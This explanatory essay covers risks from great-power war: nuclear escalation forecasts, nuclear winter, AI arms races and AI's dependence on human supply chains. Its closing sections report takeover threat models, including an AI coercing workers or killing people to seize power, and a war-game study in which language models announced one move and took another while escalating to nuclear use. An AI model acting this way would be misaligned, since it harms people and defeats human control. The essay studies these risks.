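An invasion of Taiwan would multiply the risk by less than a clash between the United States and Russia would, but specialists thought it five times as likely. If the overall risk is 5%, and an invasion has a 25% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 11.5%, then the risk without an invasion is about 2.8%, since 0.25 × 11.5% + 0.75 × 2.8% is 5%. On these figures, the possibility of an invasion accounts for more than two of the five percentage points, while the possibility of a US–Russian clash accounts for only about half a point.

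This fits poorly with another answer in the same survey. When specialists divided responsibility for a future nuclear catastrophe among pairs of rivals, they typically assigned only 10% to 15% to China and the United States, and more to Russia and NATO. Different people answered the two questions, and medians need not be consistent with each other. An invasion might also raise forecasts of catastrophe by revealing how bad relations had become, even if the catastrophe then began elsewhere.

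If safeguards failed and a weapon exploded accidentally, the median forecast would not change. About 15% of participants would lower their forecast because they thought the shock might push governments to act. A promise by the United States never to use nuclear weapons first also made no difference to the median participant.

Participants were more hopeful about practical safeguards. The median specialist thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and that reviews in every nuclear state to find and fix ways a weapon could be launched by mistake would cut it by 20%. Superforecasters put the reductions at 15% and 10%. Specialists thought six policies together, including these two, would halve the risk. But they gave the communications network only a 15% chance of being set up, or 25% if a nonprofit had $500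 million to promote it.

Small differences between such forecasts mean little. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, a panel of superforecasters gave a 1% chance of 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045. The second event requires about one-eightieth as many deaths, so it should be considerably more likely, even with a deadline five years earlier.

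The superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%. They put the chance of extinction by nuclear weapons at a little under 0.08%, about a fifth of their forecast for AI. They evidently thought that about 1 in 50 nuclear catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity would end in extinction.

### How a nuclear war might grow

Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, looked at individual crises instead. Their pilot study for the Carnegie Endowment brought 36 specialists and forecasters to three workshops in 2024, on conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 that had already killed 25 people. Participants estimated the chance of moving up through five stages:

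- At least 100 more people die.
- The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
- The adversary explodes a nuclear weapon in the region, which includes a test outside its own territory.
- The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
- The adversary strikes a US state with a nuclear weapon.

Participants could also estimate the chance of skipping stages. For one of the China crises, their estimates of the chance of reaching the last stage, all-out nuclear war, differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once every second, the war would come after an average of 11 seconds by one participant's figures and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

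Part of this spread comes from multiplying the chances of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 for the whole chain, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step therefore becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the outcome. Participants also disagreed about the most likely route to all-out war. Each tended to be confident in their own answer, but for every crisis the group named between five and eight different routes.

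They agreed more about what happens after the first nuclear explosion. In about two-thirds of the answers, a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first regional use and least likely to reach a US state. This optimism is untested, because the only country ever to use nuclear weapons faced an enemy that had none. Whether it is justified matters for the risk of extinction, because a war that stopped after one or two explosions would not threaten humanity's survival.

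Kwong and colleagues also found a neglected opportunity to discourage early nuclear alerts. Participants' figures implied that if an adversary did put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance it would do so before another 100 people had died. Agreements to discourage this might therefore help, and governments have more experience with alerts than with anything higher on the list.

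The number of weapons limits how destructive such a war could be. According to *World nuclear forces*, which gives annual estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert.

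The worst possible nuclear war is smaller than it was in 1986, when the world had more than 64,000 warheads. But although the total fell slightly in 2025, the number with operational forces rose by 100, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, ended in February 2026. Russia has 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042 and China 620, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Nuklearwaffenbestände nehmen laut SIPRI-Bericht weltweit zu*. China is adding warheads faster than any other country.

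### Soot, cold and famine

The blast, heat and radiation from a nuclear war would kill huge numbers of people, but mostly in, near and downwind of the targets. Most of the southern hemisphere would probably escape these effects. A nuclear war could threaten people everywhere mainly by cooling the climate, an effect called nuclear winter.

The process would begin with burning cities. If enough buildings catch fire at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air draws in wind from all sides and carries soot upward. Rain soon washes out soot that stays low, but soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the rain, and sunlight warms it and lifts it higher. It would spread around the world within weeks and block sunlight for years. The ground would cool, rainfall would decrease, and in many places the growing season would be too short for crops to ripen.

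In 2007 the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million metric tons of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the world cooled by 7 to 8°C for several years. By comparison, the world was about 5°C colder at the coldest point of the last ice age than in modern times.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues fed the simulated weather into models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people the remaining food could support. With 5 million tons of soot, from a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 small weapons, about 250 million people would have no food by the end of the second year. With 47 million tons, from a larger war between the same countries, the figure was 2.5 billion. With 150 million tons, it was more than 5 billion, compared with 360 million killed by the explosions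 themselves.

These figures assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. Those assumptions could make the figures too pessimistic or too optimistic. Farmers would surely try to adapt, but they might also lack fuel, fertilizer and spare parts. The largest scenario is also extreme because it uses 4,400 warheads, more than all nine nuclear states now keep with their operational forces. In a real war, attackers would aim many of those warheads at missile silos and military bases, where there is little to burn.

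The bigger dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from the 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan. The fires produced almost 4 million tons of soot, but only about 0.2 million tons reached the stratosphere, which would hardly change the climate. Robock's group had assumed 5 million tons would reach it.

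Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had modeled a suburb of Atlanta, which has far less to burn than a dense South Asian city. They also objected that the simulated fires ran for only 40 minutes and that the model left out the heat water vapor releases as it condenses, which helps smoke rise. Reisner's team ran the model again with much more fuel and still found that most of the soot stayed low. The historical evidence is inconclusive, since the bomb dropped on Hiroshima started a firestorm but the one dropped on Nagasaki did not.

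The estimates differ by a factor of about 25. If the same factor applied to the largest war, 150 million tons of soot would become 6 million, and the number of people without food would fall from more than 5 billion to about 300 million. It might not apply, because fires in other cities might behave differently. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the US National Academies reviewed the whole chain of effects, from fires to famine, and found large gaps in what scientists know, including how much fuel modern cities contain and how high the smoke would rise. They recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results.

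Even in the worst of these scenarios, more than a billion people would have food. Australia and New Zealand fare best because they grow a lot of food relative to their populations and the surrounding ocean moderates the cold. A nuclear winter could therefore be by far the worst disaster in history without coming close to causing extinction on its own. Forecasters on Metaculus similarly gave a 45% chance that a war with at least 1,000 nuclear explosions would kill more than 4 billion people, but on a similar question only a 2% chance that it would kill everyone.

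### Whether the survivors would recover

Something would then have to kill the remaining people to cause extinction, or stop them from rebuilding to make the collapse last. Clare guesses that humanity would eventually restore an industrial civilization, but thinks it could take a very long time. After the Second World War, the United States gave western Europe aid worth about $150 billion in today's money. Rebuilding after a much larger war could cost tens of trillions of dollars, with few undamaged economies left to help.

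How quickly people die would affect the survivors' chances. Suppose the world has stored enough grain to feed everyone for three months. If a war and a fast-moving disease killed 99% of people almost at once, the same grain could in principle feed the remaining 1% for 25 years, although much of it would spoil or be out of reach. In a slow famine, people would eat the stores before they died, leaving much less for the survivors. People might also fight over the food.

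If 80 million people survived and their numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would take about 460 years to return to 8 billion. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the growth of farming societies before industry, it would take about 4,600 years. Humanity would be exposed to other dangers throughout the recovery.

Natural disasters would probably not drive the survivors to extinction. For most of their history, humans survived as scattered foragers numbering far fewer than 80 million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the record of the genus *Homo* to derive an upper limit on the natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of natural extinction during a 4,600-year recovery is about 0.5%. Their most cautious limit, 1 in 14,000 a year, gives 28%, but the true rate is probably far lower.

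Nuclear winter combined with a disease released during the war seems a more plausible route to extinction than nuclear winter alone, though nobody has a good way to estimate how likely it is. The disease could go on spreading after the fighting stopped, and would reach people already weak from hunger, with few working hospitals and no international effort to contain it. A great war would also damage governments' ability to impose quarantines and develop treatments. Clare puts the risk from biological weapons in war at about the same level as the nuclear risk, and possibly higher.

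Some of the skills and materials that made the first industrial revolution possible might also be harder to find. People have already dug up much of the coal and ore closest to the surface. But the survivors would have scrap metal from the ruins, libraries, and the knowledge that engines, vaccines and electricity are possible, which no earlier society had. These advantages would fade if recovery took many centuries, since books decay and metal rusts.

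If survivors fully recovered from the collapse, they would eventually regain the ability to build nuclear weapons and face the same dangers again.

A war could also do permanent damage without causing a collapse. The Allied victory in 1945 led to a wave of new democracies and to international institutions that still exist. A different winner might have built a very different order. Clare worries that an authoritarian state that won a future world war could use digital surveillance to make its rule permanent, which could be an existential catastrophe. He guesses that such changes add about as much risk as extinction does, and so puts the chance that war directly and seriously damages humanity's long-term future this century at 0.05% to 2%.

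## How rivalry between great powers raises other risks

A war between great powers could also increase the danger from AI, engineered diseases and weapons that nobody has built yet. Fear of such a war can do the same in peacetime, because it pushes governments to take risks with new technology and makes them less willing to cooperate.

### Ord's thought experiment

In *The Precipice*, Ord asks readers to consider how much of their own estimate of this century's existential risk would disappear if they knew that the great powers would not fight each other. He guesses that about a tenth would. His estimate of the total risk is 1 in 6 (16.7%), so a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, which is 17 times the risk he assigns to nuclear war.

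These 1.7 points overlap with the other risks in Ord's table. Even if great-power wars accounted for all of the nuclear risk, eliminating that risk would account for only 0.1 of the points. Cutting the risk from unaligned AI by a tenth would account for another point. The rest would have to come mostly from reducing the risks of engineered pandemics and other new technologies.

The less likely someone thinks a war is, the more harmful they must think it would be if they accept Ord's estimate. On that estimate, the century's risk is 16.7% on average and would be 15% without a war. If the chance of war is 45%, as in Clare's main calculation, a war must raise the risk to 18.7%. If it is 23.5%, as the Samotsvety forecasters estimate, a war must raise the risk to 22.1%.

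If only the reader knows that there will be no great-power war, governments will go on fearing each other and building weapons, but if their leaders know too, they lose most of their reason to compete. Ord thinks the threat of great-power war drove most of the existential risk in the last century, which suggests that he is including the effects of fearing a war as well as fighting one.

In a world where the great powers keep the peace, they probably also get along. Some of the one-tenth reduction in risk would then come from good relations rather than the absence of war. A policy that prevented war by other means, such as larger arsenals, might reduce risk much less.

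### Clare's pathways

In 2022 Clare built a model of how competition between great powers could lead to existential catastrophe. It has three groups of pathways:

- **Tension without war.** Hostile governments find it harder to cooperate against shared dangers, and they develop new weapons faster. The United States and Russia, for example, reportedly held up a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.
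- **War itself.** The fighting could involve nuclear weapons or something more destructive that nobody has invented yet.
- **War combined with another disaster.** The winner could impose its values on the world for good, or a second catastrophe could strike while humanity was still weak.

Clare put the total risk at 1% to 2% before 2100, with more than 99% of it coming from future weapons. He estimated the risk from future weapons in three steps, separately for a century with a great-power war and a century without one.

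| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents transformative new weapons | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| Someone uses them, deliberately or by accident | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

If the first step has a 60% probability and the others are set at the midpoints of their ranges, the risk is 0.8% without a war and 3.8% with one. Clare gave a war about a 35% chance, so the weighted average is 1.9%, near the top of his range. The risk would still be 0.8% if war were impossible, so on these figures the possibility of war adds only about 1.1 points.

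The third group contributes very little. Clare gave a 1% chance that a war would lead to a worldwide totalitarian takeover, and a 1% chance that the regime would then last forever, or 1 in 10,000 overall. He gave similar odds for a second disaster killing the survivors of a war. He cited a calculation by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, in which 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups and each group has a 90% chance of dying out. The chance that all 80 die out is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 5,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, but a nuclear winter or a spreading disease would threaten many of them at once.

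Clare left the first group out of the calculation because he was too uncertain about it. Some of the academics he consulted disliked the model. The model leaves out feedback, such as new weapons making relations worse, and it ignores smaller states that might build such weapons themselves. Clare expected some of his probabilities to change by a factor of ten with more research. His total is close to Ord's 1.7 points, but both are guesses and they cover different things, so the similarity is not evidence that either is right.

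### Racing

If tension without war is a large source of risk, racing is probably the main reason. The United States and the Soviet Union developed nuclear-armed submarines and intercontinental missiles after the Second World War, when they were at peace but feared each other. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, summed up the reasoning: "If they might be doing X, we must do X". A government that fears defeat may accept a risk of accidents that it would otherwise refuse.

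Suppose two states are racing to build a decisive military AI. Each can be careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a hasty state beats a careful one four times in five. Winning is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0. The table shows how much extra risk of catastrophe a state would accept in order to be hasty. (The numbers are invented.)

| Value of losing the race | Risk accepted if the rival is hasty | Risk accepted if the rival is careful |
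|---|---|---|
| 80 (a setback) | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 20% | 16.7% |
| 0 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 60% | 37.5% |

In the bottom row, a careful state facing a hasty rival has a 20% chance of winning, which gives an expected value of 20. Haste raises the chance to 50% and the expected value to 50 if no catastrophe follows, so haste is the better choice until its risk of catastrophe exceeds 60%. The rival's haste is dangerous too, but the state faces that danger either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. A government that sees defeat as only a setback accepts about a ninth as much risk.

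The bottom row also shows when an agreement could hold. If haste adds a 30% risk, each state does better by being hasty whatever the other does, so any agreement would need strong enforcement. If haste adds a 50% risk, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is, so they mainly need a way to check on each other. Greater danger can therefore make cooperation easier, if both governments believe the danger is real. In the game models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adding existential risk can also create conditions for cooperation.

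*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by the research organization RAND, includes opposing views on whether the speed of the race is itself the danger. Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, since governments could easily miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. But rivals have good reasons to hide their progress, so a faster race could easily be a more secretive one.

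In 2022, Clare did not think military AI was an arms race yet. One estimate put AI research at about 0.7% of the US defense budget in 2020. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to accelerate military AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Some of those barriers may be pointless, but others may catch mistakes.

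### Attacking before a rival gets ahead

Fear of falling behind could also start a war through the commitment problem, which Clare worries about in the case of the United States and China. The political scientist James Fearon described this problem in the 1990s. AI could make it worse by shifting power much faster than ordinary economic growth does.

Suppose two states, A and B, share something worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. The winner of a war would take all of it. If they fought now, each side would have an even chance of winning and would lose 10 by fighting, so A can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from attacking. An equal split would give each side 50, so both would prefer it to war.

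Now suppose B will have decisive AI after one year and would then win nine wars out of ten. A could then expect only 9 from fighting over the remaining 90, which is less than the cost of the war, so B could take everything. Before then, B can give A at most the first year's 10, so A gets at most 10 by waiting and 40 by attacking. B would promise to keep sharing equally, but nothing would force it to do so.

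In practice, A would not know whether B's AI would be decisive. If it weren't, A could still expect half of the later years, worth 45. If q is the probability that the AI is decisive, waiting is worth up to 10 + 45 × (1 − q), and A does better by attacking if q is above about 33%. If each side loses 30 in a war instead of 10, the threshold rises to 78%. If each side loses more than 40, A should wait even if B's AI is certain to be decisive.

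Fearon himself doubts that AGI justifies such an attack. In his RAND essay, he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at almost the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test in advance. The defender could add decoys, or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and an AI-driven economic boom would not change that.

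If Fearon is right, q should be low and the harm from war enormous. But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons has the same motive to strike as one that is correct. It could also use sabotage, hacking or the assassination of researchers instead of open war. These would bring much less harm to the attacker, especially if nobody could prove who was responsible, although the victim might still retaliate against its main suspect.

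Mueller describes three ways to discourage such attacks. A state can protect its AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival something in return for waiting, such as a share of the technology. In the example, the first would reduce the rival's expected gain from attacking, the second would increase the losses it would expect, and the third would make waiting more attractive.

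*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes a preventive war over AGI more or less likely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the paper, in his newsletter Import AI (2025), that experts who convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may make war more likely, but that keeping leaders uninformed is hardly a good alternative. Uncertainty could make leaders panic, or it could make them hesitate to start a war over a danger that might never materialize.

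### AI in military decisions

Rivalry also encourages armed forces to use AI in their decisions, which could raise the risk of war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear operations are a low priority for the Pentagon's AI work, which concentrates on intelligence, planning and office tasks. For now, AI is more likely to influence a war through the information and advice that leaders receive.

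In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). According to Hindustan Times, an analyst in Hawaii had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials discovered the mistake.

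One of CNN's anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China might have responded to a boarding only with a protest. But the error could have caused a deadly clash between the United States and China, which nuclear specialists think would nearly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models behave in imaginary crises. In 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

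| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides used nuclear signaling in 95% of the games, but this includes alerts and posturing as well as strikes. The rates of tactical use are more alarming, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

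The results for all-out war are weak evidence. Each model took part only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7% is one case and 14% is two. To represent accidents, Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and these replacements produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong essay, objects that these accidents could escalate a crisis but not calm it. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so they may not be the only reason GPT-5.2's behavior changed.

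In a larger test, models chose nuclear options much less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each scenario described a single decision with a fixed set of options. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose to use the weapons more than 1.9% of the time.

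The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer each time on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An official who asked only once would not know that the advice might change on a second try. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often when the prompt also said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the exact rates matter less than the inconsistency and the sensitivity to pressure in the prompt.

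Better AI would not remove all the danger, because people can misjudge accurate information. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran and could either continue it or end it quickly with a nuclear strike on a city. The strike had 31.6% support when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill 2 million.

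Slovic and Lin use the term "psychic numbing" to mean that people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. When participants later saw a smaller and a deadlier nuclear strike side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but support for some kind of nuclear strike rose to 40%. The smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. An AI system that draws up options for a president could produce the same effect without making a factual error.

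The experiment did not involve AI, and its participants were members of the public rather than presidents with advisers. Its relevance to AI rests on the argument that machines will deliver warnings and interpretations faster than leaders can absorb them, which would leave less time to correct such errors of judgment.

### How rivalry can lower risk

Rivalry can also reduce some risks. Governments that fear attack pay for defenses, which can also help against accidents and natural disasters. For instance, a country that prepares for biological weapons may be better at stopping any new disease. Clare thought a tense world could even be safer if its defenses prevented more harm than its weapons caused.

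Unilateral restraint can also backfire, because if the more responsible power disarms first and a war comes anyway, the worse side is more likely to win. Clare gives the example of the 1930s, when more British and American military spending might have been good for the long-term future, even if it made war more likely, because it would have improved the chance of defeating Hitler.

Rivals are also less likely to adopt the same policies, and so to make the same mistakes. If any policy toward a new danger has a 10% chance of failing badly, a single worldwide policy has a 10% chance of failing everywhere. If three rival blocs choose independently, the chance that all three fail is only 0.1%, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. Separate policies are therefore safer when the world needs only one bloc to survive, as in an economic collapse, but more dangerous when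 one failure can harm everyone, which is the usual fear about engineered pathogens and uncontrolled AI.

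## Whether artificial intelligence could outlast humanity

If a disease killed everyone tomorrow, AI would probably stop within days, because people run the power stations, replace broken parts and make the chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

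### What keeps AI running

A data center needs constant electricity and cooling. According to Practical Engineering (2022), most telecommunications sites have batteries that last four to eight hours in a blackout, and data centers often have their own generators. These generators usually run out of fuel after a few days. Some companies are building data centers with their own power plants, though Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors cannot yet tell how reliable these plants are. The equipment also needs frequent repair. Sudden swings in AI's power use put heavy stress on it, as Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) describes.

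Data centers have already proved vulnerable in war. In March 2026, Iranian strikes knocked three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain offline. According to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), this was probably the first deliberate air attack on data centers in any war. Cooling units and generators often stand outside, so an attacker can shut down a site without hitting the servers. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), even though industry elsewhere was intact.

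The table gives rough estimates of how long systems could run after a nuclear war or industrial collapse cut off each thing they need.

| Need | What would happen to it | How long systems could run without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Chillers and pumps break or lose power | Minutes to hours at full load |
| Electricity | Power plants, lines or fuel supplies fail | Hours on batteries, days on generators |
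| Technicians | They die, fall ill or go looking for food | Days to months, until a vital part breaks |
| New chips | Factories lose power, materials and staff | Years, on fewer and fewer chips |

AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that the processors that run most AI last five to seven years. If the average is six years and chips fail at a constant rate, the share still working after t years is e^(−t/6). That is 19% after ten years, 3.6% after twenty, 0.02% after fifty and less than one in ten million after a century. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, so chips may be able to last longer than the estimate. But even if they lasted 18 years on average, only 0.4% would still work after a century.

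New chips would be very hard to make. AI Impacts points out that only a few firms can carry out each step, that these firms are scattered around the world, and that much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. The most important manufacturer, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China to begin.

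The chip supply chain can survive smaller shocks. The war with Iran cut off helium from Qatar, which provides about a third of the world's supply, and DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) warned that chipmaking could slow. Chipmakers can store only about six weeks' worth, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*. Yet ten weeks into the shortage, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* found little effect, partly because TSMC recycles 80% to 90% of its helium and the United States and Canada are large producers. A war between great powers could cut off several suppliers at once.

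Many people would likely survive even a nuclear winter, and they might keep a few data centers running in places like Australia. But they would have more urgent uses for the electricity, and the chips would wear out within a few decades, so humans would probably outlast AI in a war fought today. Survivors could run the old models again after rebuilding if someone had kept copying the files onto new drives.

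Data centers in orbit would escape the blackouts and the soot. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reports that SpaceX unveiled its first design in June 2026 and has proposed up to a million satellites. But orbital data centers would also fail eventually with nobody to repair or replace them.

### When AI could do without people

Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could copy itself indefinitely after every human had died. In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that this would require robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips and build new power stations. In the longer run, AI would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect itself from dangers such as solar storms.

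She thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts imply that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not before 2100.

Lee's doubts are mostly about robots. Their hands are much clumsier than human ones, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week can't replace a worker. He also expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a machine to do it all. Cotra thinks software limits robots more than their bodies do. She expects companies to train AI on chipmaking because demand for chips is so high, and thinks more capable AI could learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. It might also skip robots and design microscopic machines that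 copy themselves.

Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They would need about 11 years to make 20 million and 13 years to make 100 million. If output tripled every year, those times would fall to about eight and nine years. They would be longer if robots wore out quickly or if factories and components were in short supply. Denain and Rivière (2026) examine these shortages in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

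A later essay in Planned Obsolescence suggests tracking how much an industry's output would fall if all the people left. In nearly every industry today, it would fall by 100%. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could just manage without people. She thought AI research was already close to adequacy, but that chip and power production would take longer to reach it. AI would need adequacy in both to be self-sufficient.

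Until then, AI's dependence on people gives them some protection. AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would be risking its own future if it killed everyone before testing whether it could run the whole supply chain, and people would probably notice such tests. But an AI could keep skilled workers alive and force them to cooperate, which becomes easier as the number it needs falls from millions to thousands. Dependence also does not protect against an AI that misjudges its abilities, or one that kills people because someone told it to.

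### Takeover, gradual disempowerment and extinction

In a takeover, AI systems have goals their developers did not intend and seize nearly all power. In gradual disempowerment, people hand power to AI a little at a time until they cannot take it back. Either could lead to extinction or leave people alive without control over their future.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that a takeover would kill about half of living people in expectation and has about a 25% chance of causing extinction. Greenblatt considers three causes:

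- **Industrial expansion (15% chance of extinction).** AI might destroy the environment people need, for instance by boiling the oceans.
- **A wish to harm people (4%).** Training might leave AI with strange preferences about humans, or another power might reward it for killing them.
- **The takeover itself (5%).** Killing people might make a takeover easier, and failed attempts could also be deadly.

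If these are independent, the combined probability is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 22%, which is close to his rounded 25%. If humanity survives, he still expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people who die is therefore 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51%.

The extinction estimate would be higher if AI had to give up much to spare people. Greenblatt thinks sparing them would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources AI could eventually reach, so even a slight wish to keep people alive might be enough. He gives an 85% chance that AI would have at least a slight motive to do so, either from training or because others, such as aliens, might reward it for sparing people. He gives an 80% chance that a slight motive would be enough, which makes the combined chance about 68%.

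One commenter on his essay puts the chance of any such motive at no more than 10% to 15%. That lowers the combined chance to about 10% and makes extinction far more likely. Nobody has evidence about the motives of an AI powerful enough to take over, so the estimate depends heavily on this one guess.

Greenblatt's estimate also depends on his definitions. He counts forcibly rewriting someone's mind as death, and he includes extinction up to 300 years after the takeover. By his figures, a 10% chance of a takeover this century would add 2.5 percentage points of extinction risk, some of it after 2100. The other 7.5 points are the chance that humanity survives but loses control.

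Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), also distinguishes loss of control from death. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment. He wrote in September 2026 that "most people could die" in that case, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

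Humanity could gradually lose power even if AI never disobeyed anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well mainly because they depend on human participation. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, who spend it on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Culture also depends on people to spread it, so ideas that destroy their followers tend to die out.

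If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, companies and countries that keep people in charge will fall behind those that do not. Governments might then behave more like oil states, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they do not depend on taxing them. Each remedy has a drawback. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, for example, citizens will depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

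Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe one, AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials until they cannot afford to live. This could end in human extinction without anyone intending it. It would also tend to make AI self-sufficient, since companies would have automated the whole supply chain for profit.

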